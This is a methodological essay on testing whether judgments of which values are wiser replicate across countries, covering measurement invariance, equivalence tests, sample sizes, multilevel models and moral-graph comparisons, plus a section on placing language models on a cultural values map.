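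In his own test, Sokolov first fitted Welzel's model to the pooled answers from 99 countries, where the fit was mediocre but not clearly unacceptable. He then fitted it separately in each of the ten zones, using answers from 2010 to 2014. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or indistinguishable from zero. In some zones he had to remove questions before the software could find a solution. The index therefore failed at the configural level, the weakest of the three. Maksim Rudnev, who later led the twelve-country study of wisdom, had similar trouble with the index's predecessor. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), he recalls that his models never converged because the countries differed too much.

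One component, the three questions on choice, held up. These questions had high loadings in every zone, and with the Bayesian approximate method they passed the metric and scalar tests across both the zones and the survey's countries. Sokolov adds that researchers are still working out how to apply this method. He thinks the questions passed because nearly all traditional societies had strict rules about sex and the family, so people everywhere recognise what is at stake. He considers permissive parenting and political liberty more Western concerns. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing which component passed.

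Autonomy, the component closest to the running example, did not pass. The question format may be part of the reason, since respondents can pick only five qualities and each pick leaves less room for the others. The separate percentages for obedience and imagination are still useful for choosing countries, but a team shouldn't treat sums like the 0.55 and 0.29 above as measurements of how much Americans and Nigerians value autonomy.

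### Welzel's case against the test

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), arguing that an invariance test is the wrong test for this kind of index. The test assumes a reflective measure, in which a trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. They regard their index as formative, meaning that the parts make up the total, as in a decathlon score. Good shot-putters need not be good at the 1,500 metres, but the total is still informative about an athlete.

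In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel calls the underlying idea "compositional substitutability". Two countries may reach the same total, one mainly through sexual freedom and the other mainly through gender equality. He regards the totals as equivalent if the same consequences follow in both countries.

Welzel and Inglehart also say that the index describes countries, not personalities. Individual answers contain a lot of random error, which averages out across a country. The components do correlate much more strongly between countries than between people. They also judge the index by how well it predicts other things. By their count, their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

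In 2021 Welzel and several colleagues added an argument from arithmetic. When nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer to a question, there is little variation left for other answers to correlate with. For two yes-or-no questions with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ saying yes, where $p_1$ is the smaller, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If 50% of people say yes to one story and 60% to another, the correlation between their answers can be at most 0.82. If the shares are 60% and 95%, it can be at most 0.28. Two countries with different averages can therefore show different patterns of correlation even if everyone understands the questions the same way. On this view, when countries' averages are far apart, a failed test is weak evidence that people understand the questions differently.

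### The replies

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object to each part of this. They say that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason to regard the index as formative and ignores how hard formative measures are to validate. A thought experiment by Sokolov supports them. If the next wave of the survey dropped the questions on voice, researchers would probably still use the other nine questions to estimate how emancipative each country was. That makes sense only if the components are interchangeable signs of one thing.

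They answer the arithmetic by pointing out that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models estimate the correlation between people's inner impressions, which has no such ceiling. Suppose the impressions behind two stories correlate at 0.5 in each of two countries. If half the people in the first country say yes to each story, their yes-or-no answers correlate at 0.33. If 95% of people in the second say yes to each, their answers correlate at only 0.20. A model that treats the answers as ordinary numbers would show this as a difference between the countries, but a categorical model should estimate 0.5 in both.

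Meuleman and colleagues also argue that links with outside variables can't replace the test, because those links are informative only if the scores are comparable. They give two examples in which ignoring failed invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. If surveys in poorer countries share a fault that lowers scores on the emancipative index, the index will correlate with wealth even if the values themselves don't. Averaging the scores within each country won't remove the error, because it affects everyone there. The distortion may be modest, though. When Sokolov corrected the choice scores for measurement error, their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country weakened only from −0.50 to −0.44.

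*Against the Mainstream* (2023), a rejoinder from Welzel's side, maintains that there is a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. It also maintains that this non-invariance does not affect the index's power to explain and predict. It especially criticizes the "mainstream version" of multigroup factor analysis. If this means models that treat answers as ordinary numbers, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. However, the index still failed in 2018 when Sokolov used a method designed for categorical answers, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

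Some statisticians go further than Welzel and deny that comparing countries requires invariance at all. They argue that a set of six stories can have a meaningful average result in each country even if one story works differently in India, just as a drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. They also object to partial invariance, where the software ignores the stories that work differently, because the United States might then be compared with India on one set of stories and with Nigeria on another.

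### What carries over to upgrade judgments

Welzel's view of the index as a sum of parts suits a moral graph better than it suits the index, because most of the graph's edges have no obvious trait in common. But each edge still has to mean the same thing in each country, and treating the graph as a sum of parts doesn't establish that it does. If the Russian story uses a word for curiosity that suggests prying, that edge is wrong in Russia, regardless of the results for the other 99 edges.

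When people sometimes give the opposite of their usual answer to a yes-or-no question, directional scores shrink, as calculated earlier. This random error doesn't average out in a larger sample.

The argument from arithmetic matters here because Americans reportedly agreed overwhelmingly about many of the original stories. The categorical model removes the bias but can't supply the missing information. In the example where 95% say yes to each of two stories, only about 3 of 250 readers would say no to both, and the estimated correlation depends heavily on those few. The estimate would be about 0.1 if only one reader did so and about 0.8 if six did, and either could easily happen by chance. When nearly everyone in a country endorses the stories, a failed test there may mean nothing, and a passed test may only mean that the data were too weak to reveal a problem. The team should therefore check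 the share of yes answers in each country before it interprets the fit indices.

Correlations with outside measures, such as national wealth, are a poor way to validate an upgrade across countries. If the directional score for curiosity over discipline were higher in richer countries, the cause could be that wealth changes what people consider wise, or that the stories suit readers in rich countries. With only six or eight countries, the correlation would also be very imprecise. Correlations within a country are more useful. If Nigerians who call curiosity wiser are also more likely to prefer the chatbot reply that appeals to the boy's curiosity, they probably understood the story, and this check doesn't require Nigerian scores to be comparable with American ones.

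The average over a fixed set of stories is a valid measure only of how people in each country responded to those texts. It can't show why their responses differed, and a mistranslation changes the average as easily as a real disagreement does.

### Choices after a failed test

Suppose a team has directional scores for three stories about moves from obedience to autonomy, and the set fails because of the story about the arranged marriage.

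| Story | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter chooses her own degree | +40 | +38 |
| A nurse questions a senior doctor | +35 | +34 |
| A young man turns down an arranged marriage | +45 | −6 |
| Average of all three | +40 | +22 |
| Average without the marriage story | +37.5 | +36 |

Indians and Americans agree about the degree and the nurse, but Indians don't share the American view of the marriage. This pattern is lost in the averages, from which the team could report either that Indians favour autonomy about half as strongly as Americans or that the two countries hardly differ. Reporting each upgrade separately preserves the pattern. A moral graph also needs separate results, since a model would follow particular edges and not a national average. However, each result then rests on fewer answers, and the team can no longer make a general claim about autonomy.

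Repairing the marriage story makes sense if interviews or a second translation show that the text is at fault. Shalom Schwartz did something similar with his 21-question scale of human values, which the European Social Survey uses. According to Sokolov, researchers found that the scale was not comparable across countries, and Schwartz then produced a refined version that later proved approximately invariant in Europe. The team would have to test the repaired story on new participants, because a version adjusted until it fits one sample may fit only that sample. If the original story is sound, dropping it would remove a real disagreement.

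A team can also compare only the countries that pass the test. This is honest, but the remaining countries tend to resemble each other. Alemán and Woods, for example, were left with a few Western societies. A study of whether Nigerians and Indians agree with Americans about which values are wiser gains little from showing that Canadians do. A team that takes this approach should name the excluded countries in the same sentence as the result.

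Modelling the differences between countries keeps more of them in the comparison. Sokolov (2021) applied alignment, which estimates the pattern with the fewest differing loadings and thresholds, to the survey's measure of how far people hold liberal notions of democracy. The measure failed the scalar test, but he judged that alignment could recover the country averages quite precisely. The companion measure of authoritarian notions of democracy failed at the configural level, so there was no common scale to align. Modelling may therefore help if the stories measure the same trait and only some thresholds differ. Since each method relies on a different untestable assumption about which stories are sound, the team should use at least two and report whether the order of the countries changes.

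The last option is to claim only a direction, not a strength, for example that people in both countries think the daughter became wiser and would not say so of the reverse change. That requires a meaningful zero point in each country but not scalar invariance. This claim works well alongside the upgrade-by-upgrade report, and the two together should be the default. Before fieldwork, the team should write down which option it will use, because the table above supports three different headlines and a team that chooses afterwards can pick the one it likes.

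### A picture of progress inside the score

The second lesson of the dispute is that even if the index had passed every test, it couldn't show whether valuing obedience is less wise. The scoring already counts valuing obedience as further from emancipation, so a respondent who picks it as an important quality in children loses a third of a point on autonomy. Sokolov concludes that the index measures how far a country is from the ideal of a liberal and equal society, and calls this normative measurement.

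Welzel sees nothing wrong with a measure based on a norm, and points out that medicine couldn't define health without one. The comparison works for someone who openly wants to measure distance from a liberal ideal, but not for a value-upgrade study, because the study is meant to find out whether a parent gains or loses wisdom by moving away from obedience.

Low scores are also harder to interpret than high ones. Welzel and Inglehart found that the index's components correlate more strongly in countries with more education and technology, and they take this as a sign that modernisation makes people's values more consistent. Sokolov suggests instead that surveys give more reliable results in such countries. If he is right, the lowest scores are also the least certain.

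A team using a moral graph can repeat the mistake. Suppose it gives each country a point for every one of 100 American edges that a majority there endorses. The United States will score close to 100, because American majorities chose the edges. If Nigeria scores 60, the gap doesn't show that Nigerians are behind, since the scores might be reversed if the team had started with 100 edges from Nigerian interviews. Even in a crossed design, where every country contributes upgrades, the total depends on how many come from each. The economist Millimet, using simulations and data on the 2024 US election, likewise finds that conclusions often depend on which composite index the researcher chose.

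The World Values Survey asked 40 questions about values in every wave between 1981 and 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice. The countries' averages drifted apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. Averages in Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved towards emancipative answers, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about where they were. Neighbouring countries became more alike. These trends make a ranking of countries harder to defend than if all of them seemed to be moving along the same path and some had simply started later.

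Some of these differences could still come from countries changing in the same direction at different speeds. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Pakistan is harder to fit into this pattern. The share who picked obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia between the first and latest surveys there, but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

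Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the whole divergence. A poor translation that stays the same from wave to wave shifts every result for that country equally, so it doesn't affect the measured change over time. The three questions in the component that passed Sokolov's test, on acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and abortion, are among the seven on which countries diverged most. The divergence has slowed in recent waves, so it may not continue.

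These figures don't measure whether people think the changes were wise. An Australian who no longer picks obedience may still believe her grandparents were right about it. But the Pakistani figures are a good reason not to treat a Pakistani majority for discipline as an early stage of the Australian view. They also mean that a replication describes people's views at the time it was run, so a team should expect to repeat the study.

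### Language models on the same map

Researchers now give the survey's questions to language models and place the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose two axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked how steady these positions are. They asked twelve models ten questions and located their answers relative to 88 countries. They repeated the questions with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they then calculated

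$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio adds how much a model's answer varies between seeds to how much it varies between instructions, then divides the total by how much the average answers of the different models vary. It was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which means the noise exceeded the differences between models. The ratio can also be high because all the models answer alike, which would not make any single answer unreliable. The effect of tone is easier to interpret. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, and another by only 0.1. Every model that could be placed was in the self-expression half of the map under neutral instructions, so the general lean toward self-expression looks real even though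 the exact positions don't.

Many of the twelve models are small, and newer ones may be steadier. But even a perfectly steady model would be placed on a map of countries, and Alemán and Woods disputed whether countries can be compared on that map's two axes. If Nigeria's position partly reflects how Nigerians understood the questions, so does a model's distance from Nigeria. A high score for self-expression is also not a sign of wisdom in either a country or a model.

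In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for the same axes, each with two defensible courses of action, and gave them to twenty models. The order of the models stayed much the same across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, but their scores sometimes shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Stable rankings are enough to show which model is more traditional, but not to apply a majority rule, because a shift of that size can move an answer from 60% to 40%. Didenko and colleagues also reviewed fourteen earlier instruments and found reliability statistics for only three.

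In one test, the values that models expressed in a questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with the values in their free-text responses to situations. A team that wants a model to write transition stories therefore can't choose one by its place on the cultural map. The team should have each candidate model write a few pairs of stories, one forward and one reversed, and let readers in each country judge them.

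## Deciding whether the direction of an upgrade replicates

Suppose the change from discipline to curiosity has a directional score of +38 in the United States and +6 in Nigeria. An analyst could report that the upgrade replicates because both scores are positive, or that it fails to replicate because the Nigerian score does not differ significantly from zero. A team should therefore publish its rule for judging replication before fieldwork.

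### A rule with four verdicts

The rule starts with the smallest directional score (forward share minus reversed share) that matters. People who would give the same answer to both stories don't affect the score, because they raise both shares equally or raise neither. A score of +10 means that, out of every 100 people, 10 more would endorse only the move to curiosity than would endorse only the move to discipline.

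Ten points is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't follow from any statistical rule. A developer who wants a model to give the same advice to every parent in a country might require 20 points.

With a minimum of 10, the upgrade replicates if the 95% confidence interval for the score is entirely above zero, and it reverses if the interval is entirely below zero. If the 90% interval is entirely between −10 and +10, people in that country have no overall preference that matters. Otherwise, there is no verdict. The table shows four imaginary countries with 392 readers per story, which gives margins of about 7 points for the 95% interval and 6 for the 90%.

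| Country | Score | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | +12 | +5 to +19 | +6 to +18 | Replication |
| L | +2 | −5 to +9 | −4 to +8 | No preference that matters |
| M | +6 | −1 to +13 | 0 to +12 | No verdict |
| N | −11 | −18 to −4 | −17 to −5 | Reversal |

The 90% interval comes from an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the score is zero, so a small sample usually gives a non-significant result whether or not people prefer one value. An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the score is at least 10 points away from zero. It combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against +10 and one against −10, and both reject exactly when the 90% interval lies between those limits. The scores in L and M are both non-significant, but only L's shows that any overall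 preference is small.

In a very large sample, a score can be significantly above zero and still be too small to matter. With 2,000 readers per story, a score of +5 has a 95% interval of about +2 to +8. To avoid reporting trivial preferences as replications, the team should decide in advance that the equivalence test takes priority over the significance test in such cases.

Even a precise score near zero can hide a divided country. Both shares are 50% if half the people would say yes to both stories and half no to both, but also if half would endorse only curiosity and half only discipline. Each participant reads only one story, so the answers look the same in both cases. The team can tell the cases apart by inviting some participants back after two weeks to judge the opposite direction.

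The score also doesn't show whether most people see a gain in wisdom. If 40% say yes to the forward story and 20% to the reversed one, the score is +20, even though fewer than half said yes to either story. A team that wants to draw an edge should therefore also report the share who say yes to the forward story.

### Direction and strength in moral dilemmas

Psychologists have already used the trolley problem to compare directions across many countries. In this problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In a version called Switch, someone can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, diverting it saves the five only because the one worker's body stops it. In Footbridge, someone can stop it by pushing a large man into its path.

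Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers given in 10 languages by 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each visitor answered all three dilemmas in random order, and each country had at least 200 participants. In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%.

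The direction was the same in every country, but its strength varied. The gap between Switch and Loop varied among countries with small samples but was much more uniform among countries with large ones, which suggests that most of the variation was chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, so those differences are probably real.

Smaller samples had given less consistent results. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) included the same dilemmas in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 psychology findings in many places. According to Awad and colleagues, people significantly preferred Switch to Loop in 11 of 19 countries, where the median sample was 149 people per dilemma. In six countries, with a median of 59, the preference was not significant. In the other two, with a median of 39, the preference was reversed, but not significantly.

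Chance alone could explain the results in those two countries, without any cultural difference. If the true shares were 81% and 72%, a country with 39 people per dilemma would show the opposite order about 17% of the time. Among 19 countries with samples like these, chance would produce about one or two apparent reversals.

The agreement across 42 countries also has limits. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. Such men may resemble each other across countries more than their compatriots do. *Universals and variations* attributes the common order to basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that it gives no evidence for this. If people across countries agreed that curiosity is wiser than discipline, the reason would be similarly unclear, since they could agree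 because of human nature, similar schools or the same persuasive story.

Explaining differences in strength is even harder. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifice more in countries where it is easier to form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the Asian countries, this correlation was 0.83 for the Loop dilemma, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.98. They also found that the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia. A study of only the United States and China would therefore exaggerate the gap between East and West.

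### An inconclusive result in the East

For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data from 27,502 people in 45 countries. They grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. One hypothesis was that people find a sacrifice less acceptable if someone has to use personal force, such as pushing the victim. This hypothesis held in all three clusters. On a nine-point scale, personal force lowered acceptability by 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West.

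Another hypothesis was that personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. In the West, personal force lowered acceptability by an extra 1.23 points in such cases, and the evidence was very strong. The extra reduction was 1.00 points in the South, where the evidence fell just short of the researchers' threshold. In the East, the estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

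Bago and colleagues called the Eastern result inconclusive, not a failure to replicate. They had calculated that each cluster needed 1,800 people. After exclusions, the East had 323 and the South 690, compared with 2,971 in the West. The Eastern result also changed with the exclusion rules. When the researchers kept people who already knew this kind of dilemma, the estimate changed to an extra reduction of 0.85, although the evidence remained inconclusive. With no exclusions, the evidence in the East became strong.

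The exclusions removed 81% of the sample, mostly because over half the participants already knew such dilemmas. Confusion was a reason to exclude 19% of participants in the Eastern cluster but only 9% in the Western one. A value-upgrade team should decide in advance whom it will exclude, set its sample size for those who remain, and report the results with and without exclusions. If far more people in Nigeria than in the United States fail an attention check, dropping them could change whom the Nigerian sample represents.

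### Repeating the upgrade in the United States

An American upgrade should pass the rule in a new American sample before people in other countries judge it. If it fails in the new American sample, a failure in Nigeria is not evidence about Nigerian culture.

*Many Labs 2* shows that findings often fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to culture. It tested 28 published findings on 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 replicated, and the median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Nine effects went in the opposite direction from the original. For 11 findings, results varied between samples by more than chance, and most of those were among the largest effects. The weak effects were mostly weak everywhere, so a team that had repeated one of them only in Turkey might have wrongly blamed Turkish culture for the failure.

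The majorities behind American edges are likely to shrink too, because the original trial selected pairs that had a majority. If Americans are evenly split on a pair and 15 of them judge it, the pair has a 50% chance of becoming an edge. When it does, on average 60% of the 15 will have said yes. Edges with overwhelming support can also fail, because nobody has judged their reversed stories yet.

The repeat should use the same procedure as the study abroad, with the same number of stories per person and no interview beforehand. Running it first can save a lot of money. If 8 of 20 upgrades fail in the United States, a team that planned to test all 20 in 11 other countries avoids paying for about 69,000 judgments. In the crossed design, a Nigerian upgrade should first pass in Nigeria.

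The team then needs another American sample for the comparison itself, because upgrades that pass the repeat tend to have inflated scores. Suppose the upgrades each have a true score of +10 and 100 people read each story in the repeat. Only scores of about +14 or more are significant, so the upgrades that pass have an average score of about +18. A country with a true score of +10 would seem to agree only about half as strongly as the United States. With 392 readers per story, the average among those that pass is only about +11.

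### How many people to ask

To detect a directional score of $\delta$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each story needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[F(1-F) + R(1-R)]}{\delta^2}$$

readers, where $F$ and $R$ are the shares who say "wiser" to the forward and the reversed story. Power of 80% means that the study will detect a true score of that size four times out of five. The number is largest when both shares are near 50%, and for a score of 10 points it is then 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392. An upgrade needs twice that, 784 judgments in each country.

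The table shows what this means for 20 upgrades in 12 countries if each person judges ten stories, each about a different upgrade.

| Smallest score to detect | Readers per story | Judgments in total | People per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 753,600 | 3,140 × 2 = 6,280 |
| 10 points | 392 | 188,160 | 1,568 |
| 15 points | 174 | 83,520 | 696 |
| 20 points | 98 | 47,040 | 392 |

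These sample sizes are the minimums for simple random samples. If weighting and interviewing neighbours raise the variance by half, a 10-point minimum requires about 2,350 people per country. Interviewing neighbours may add less variance than this assumes if a computer assigns the directions at random within each neighbourhood, because a habit of saying yes that neighbours share then affects both stories and largely cancels out.

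Equivalence tests need slightly more readers. If the true score is zero, 392 readers per story give a 75% chance of showing that the score lies within 10 points of zero, and about 430 give an 80% chance. Comparing the strength of two countries' preferences requires even more. Detecting a 10-point difference between the American and Nigerian scores takes about 784 readers per story in each country.

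With 20 upgrades and 12 countries, the team will run 240 tests. If no upgrade had a direction anywhere, about 12 tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance, and about six of those would appear as reversals. The strictest common correction divides the 5% level by 240, which raises the number of readers needed from 392 to about 1,035. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires fewer readers and limits the expected share of false results among those the team declares significant.

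More readers can't compensate for too few stories. Suppose the scores for different pairs of stories about the same upgrade have a standard deviation of 10 points. With four pairs, this variation alone gives the average score a standard error of 5 points. Combined with the 3.6-point standard error from having 392 readers per direction, the total is 6.1 points and the 95% margin is 12, too wide to detect a 10-point score. With 16 pairs and the same number of readers, the margin is about 8.5. Some of the uncertainty from the choice of stories cancels out when comparing countries that judged the same ones, but it still matters for the claim that an upgrade has a direction at all.

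The sample size also affects how strict a team's rule for replication can be. If an upgrade has a true score of +10 in all 12 countries, each country has an 80% chance of a significant result, so the chance that all 12 do is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%. On average, two or three countries would miss significance by chance, and readers would look for something those countries have in common. Requiring a significant result in every country makes sense only for strong upgrades. An upgrade with a true score of +20 everywhere would almost certainly pass in all 12.

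### One model for people, upgrades and countries

Testing each score separately ignores what the scores have in common. A multilevel model estimates them together, along with how much people, upgrades and countries vary. For person $i$ in country $c$ who reads a story about upgrade $u$, it can take this form:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\big(a + a_i + a_{uc} + x\,(d + d_u + d_c + d_{uc})\big)$$

$\Phi$ means the same as in the earlier models, and $x$ is +1 for a forward story and −1 for a reversed one. The $a$ terms describe yes-saying on average ($a$), for this person ($a_i$), and for this upgrade in this country ($a_{uc}$). They don't depend on the story's direction.

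The terms labelled $d$ describe direction, and $d$ itself is the average across all upgrades and countries. An upgrade with a high $d_u$ has strong support across countries. A country with a low $d_c$ favours the forward direction less across the whole set, perhaps because most of the upgrades came from elsewhere or because people there answered more carelessly. The last term, $d_{uc}$, measures how far a country departs from the general pattern on one upgrade. If Indians agree with Americans about everything except the arranged marriage story, that story will have a strongly negative $d_{uc}$ in India. If several pairs of stories describe each upgrade, the model should also include a term for the pair.

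The model pulls uncertain scores towards the average, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an upgrade averages +20 across countries, the true scores have a standard deviation of 15, and one country has a measured score of −5. With only 50 readers per story, the model would estimate about +3 for that country, so the apparent reversal disappears. With 392 readers per story, it would estimate about −4. Shrinkage protects against noise, but it can also hide a real reversal in a country with a small sample. The team should publish both the measured scores and the model's estimates.

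### How an average can hide reversals

The direction of an upgrade can reverse in some countries even when the average across countries is +20. If the countries' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the share below zero is $\Phi(-20/15)$, or about 9%. Among 12 countries drawn from that distribution, there is a 68% chance that at least one has a true score below zero.

Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, describe the same problem in psychology. In one example, the average effect is 0.45 standard deviations, but the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.33, so about 95% of them lie between −0.20 and 1.10. That range includes effects in the opposite direction.

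A survey of 150 meta-analyses and 57 sets of close replications, which repeat a study with the same materials, found that results varied a great deal in the meta-analyses but only moderately in the close replications. The studies in a meta-analysis usually test the same idea in different ways. A study that gives every country the same translated stories is a close replication. If the team replaces the Capitol riot with a local event in each country, it should expect the scores to vary more, even if people's values don't differ.

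The observed spread also includes chance variation. With 50 readers per story, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, so scores from 12 countries with identical views would still have a standard deviation of about 10. The model has to subtract this chance variation to estimate the true spread. Linden and Hönekopp warn that the estimate is often very uncertain when there are few studies and can wrongly come out as zero.

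A dozen countries are too few to estimate the spread precisely, even if the team measures each score perfectly. If the scores' standard deviation is 15, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all the countries the sample represents runs from about 11 to 25. With an average of +20, the share of those countries below zero could be between 3% and 22%. With six countries and the same standard deviation, the interval runs from about 9 to 37.

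All these figures assume that the countries are a random sample and that their scores follow a bell curve. A team that picks countries because they might disagree violates the first assumption. The second fails if the countries fall into distinct groups. Suppose nine countries score +30 and three score −10. The average is +20 and the standard deviation is about 17, so a bell curve would put 12% of countries below zero, but 25% are actually below zero. A plot of all 12 scores would show the two groups.

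Failing to detect differences between countries is weak evidence that they agree. *Many Labs 2* reported little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues point out that 39% of the participants in *Many Labs 2* came from the United States and that the study recruited through universities and an online platform. The study also divided countries into only two categories, which put Chile in one with Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other.

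Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated studies of this kind and found that they had little power to detect cultural differences. When they reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the effects grew slightly but the original conclusions hardly changed. The data therefore can't show whether culture matters little or the project couldn't detect its influence. Before fieldwork, a value-upgrade team should simulate its own study with different amounts of true variation between countries and check how often its analysis would find that variation.

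### A test for effects that change sign

An ordinary test for differences between countries can't settle whether the direction changes, because it would be significant even if all 12 countries favoured curiosity, with scores of +40 in six and +15 in the other six. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a more suitable test in 1985, to find out whether a medical treatment that helps some groups of patients harms others or only helps them less.

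For a value upgrade, the test assumes that all the true scores are zero or positive, or all are zero or negative, and checks whether the data contradict this. The team divides each country's score $D_c$ by its standard error $s_c$, squares the result, and adds up the positive and the negative scores separately:

$$Q^{+} = \sum_{D_c > 0} \frac{D_c^2}{s_c^2}, \qquad Q^{-} = \sum_{D_c < 0} \frac{D_c^2}{s_c^2}$$

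The smaller sum is evidence of a change in direction, at the 5% level, if it exceeds 2.71 for two countries, 7.48 for six or 12.60 for twelve. The limit rises because chance alone produces more negative scores when there are more countries.

Suppose 11 countries have clearly positive scores and India scores −10, each with a standard error of 3.6. India contributes about 7.8 to $Q^-$, which is below 12.60, so the Gail-Simon test finds no change in direction. Yet India's 95% interval, −17 to −3, is entirely below zero. The results differ because the test allows for the possibility that the team singled out India because it had the lowest of the 12 scores.

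A prediction made in advance avoids much of this penalty. If the team wrote down before fieldwork that Indians would reject this upgrade, it can test India alone and has an 80% chance of detecting a true score of −10. If it made no prediction and only India disagrees, the Gail-Simon test has about a 23% chance of detecting the reversal. A significant result for a country nobody singled out in advance is a good reason to repeat the study there before announcing a reversal.

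### From single edges to the whole graph

The simplest way to compare two countries' moral graphs is to count the edges that point the same way, then compare that count with what chance would produce. If Nigerian directions had nothing to do with American ones, about 10 of 20 edges would still match. Twelve or more would match a quarter of the time, and only 15 or more would be unlikely. These figures assume that the edges are independent, which they aren't if many of them share a value such as curiosity. The team should also report how many edges have no verdict, because leaving them out can make agreement look higher or lower than it is.

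Pooling the answers from several countries can create loops that no single country has. Take three imaginary countries with equal numbers of participants, each of which ranks three values clearly:

| Country | Least wise | In between | Wisest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Discipline | Curiosity | Duty to the family |
| Q | Curiosity | Duty to the family | Discipline |
| R | Duty to the family | Discipline | Curiosity |

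In two of the three countries, people consider curiosity wiser than discipline; in two, they consider discipline wiser than duty; and in two, they consider duty wiser than curiosity. If preferences are equally strong everywhere, the pooled graph forms a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops when a question is really about who gains and loses power, and suggest using separate models or a vote then. This loop involves no conflict over power, and omitting its edges, as they did in the American graph, would leave the model without a recommendation in three countries that each have a clear one. The team should therefore look for loops within each country before it pools data.

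Loops can also come from noise. If people have no real preference among three values and the team draws a directed edge between each pair anyway, a quarter of the possible patterns are loops. Most of these loops disappear if the team draws only the edges that pass the rule. If a loop remains within one country and all its edges have large scores, that would be evidence against the assumption that judgments of wisdom are transitive.

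Whether countries share a winning value is a separate matter, because PageRank passes a value's score along its arrows. Suppose Americans and Nigerians agree that curiosity is wiser than both discipline and obedience. Americans also consider curiosity wiser than duty to the family, and Nigerians the opposite. These are the PageRank scores relative to a value with no incoming arrows, with the usual constant of 0.85:

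| Edge between curiosity and duty | Curiosity | Duty to the family | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to curiosity (United States) | 3.55 | 1.00 | Curiosity |
| Curiosity to duty (Nigeria) | 2.70 | 3.30 | Duty to the family |
| No verdict, so no arrow | 2.70 | 1.00 | Curiosity |

Two of three edges agree, but the winners differ. The last row shows how a small sample can hide that difference. If the true Nigerian score for the move from curiosity to duty is +10 and each story has 392 readers, about one study in five will fail to detect the edge, and the results will wrongly suggest that Nigerians share the American winner.

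The team can measure how stable a winner is by drawing participants at random from its own data, with replacement, rebuilding the graph, and repeating this 1,000 times. If duty to the family wins in 950 of the graphs, the ranking hardly depends on who happened to take part, but if it wins in only 550, the team should report that it can't identify a winner. The team should also repeat the analysis with different stories and with doubtful values cards merged or kept apart, because resampling people doesn't test the effect of those choices.

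The comparison should also match how a developer would use the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model. If the model learns to follow the highest-ranked value in each context, the two countries only need to agree on which value that is. If it learns from the order of all the values that apply, differences lower in the ranking also affect the model.

### What each pattern of results leaves open

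The table lists the main patterns a team could find and the explanations that the scores alone cannot rule out.

| Result | What the team can report | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| The upgrade fails in the American repeat | Nothing about other cultures | The original majority was chance, it depended on a one-sided story, or the interview influenced it |
| Positive scores of similar size in both countries | The direction replicates | People agree about the values, the forward stories are better everywhere, or both samples contain the same kind of people |
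| Positive in both countries but smaller abroad | The direction replicates | Support is weaker abroad, people there answer less consistently, or one value has a poor translation |
| Clearly negative abroad | The direction reverses in this sample | People disagree about the values, a translated word has an unpleasant overtone, or the situation means something different there |
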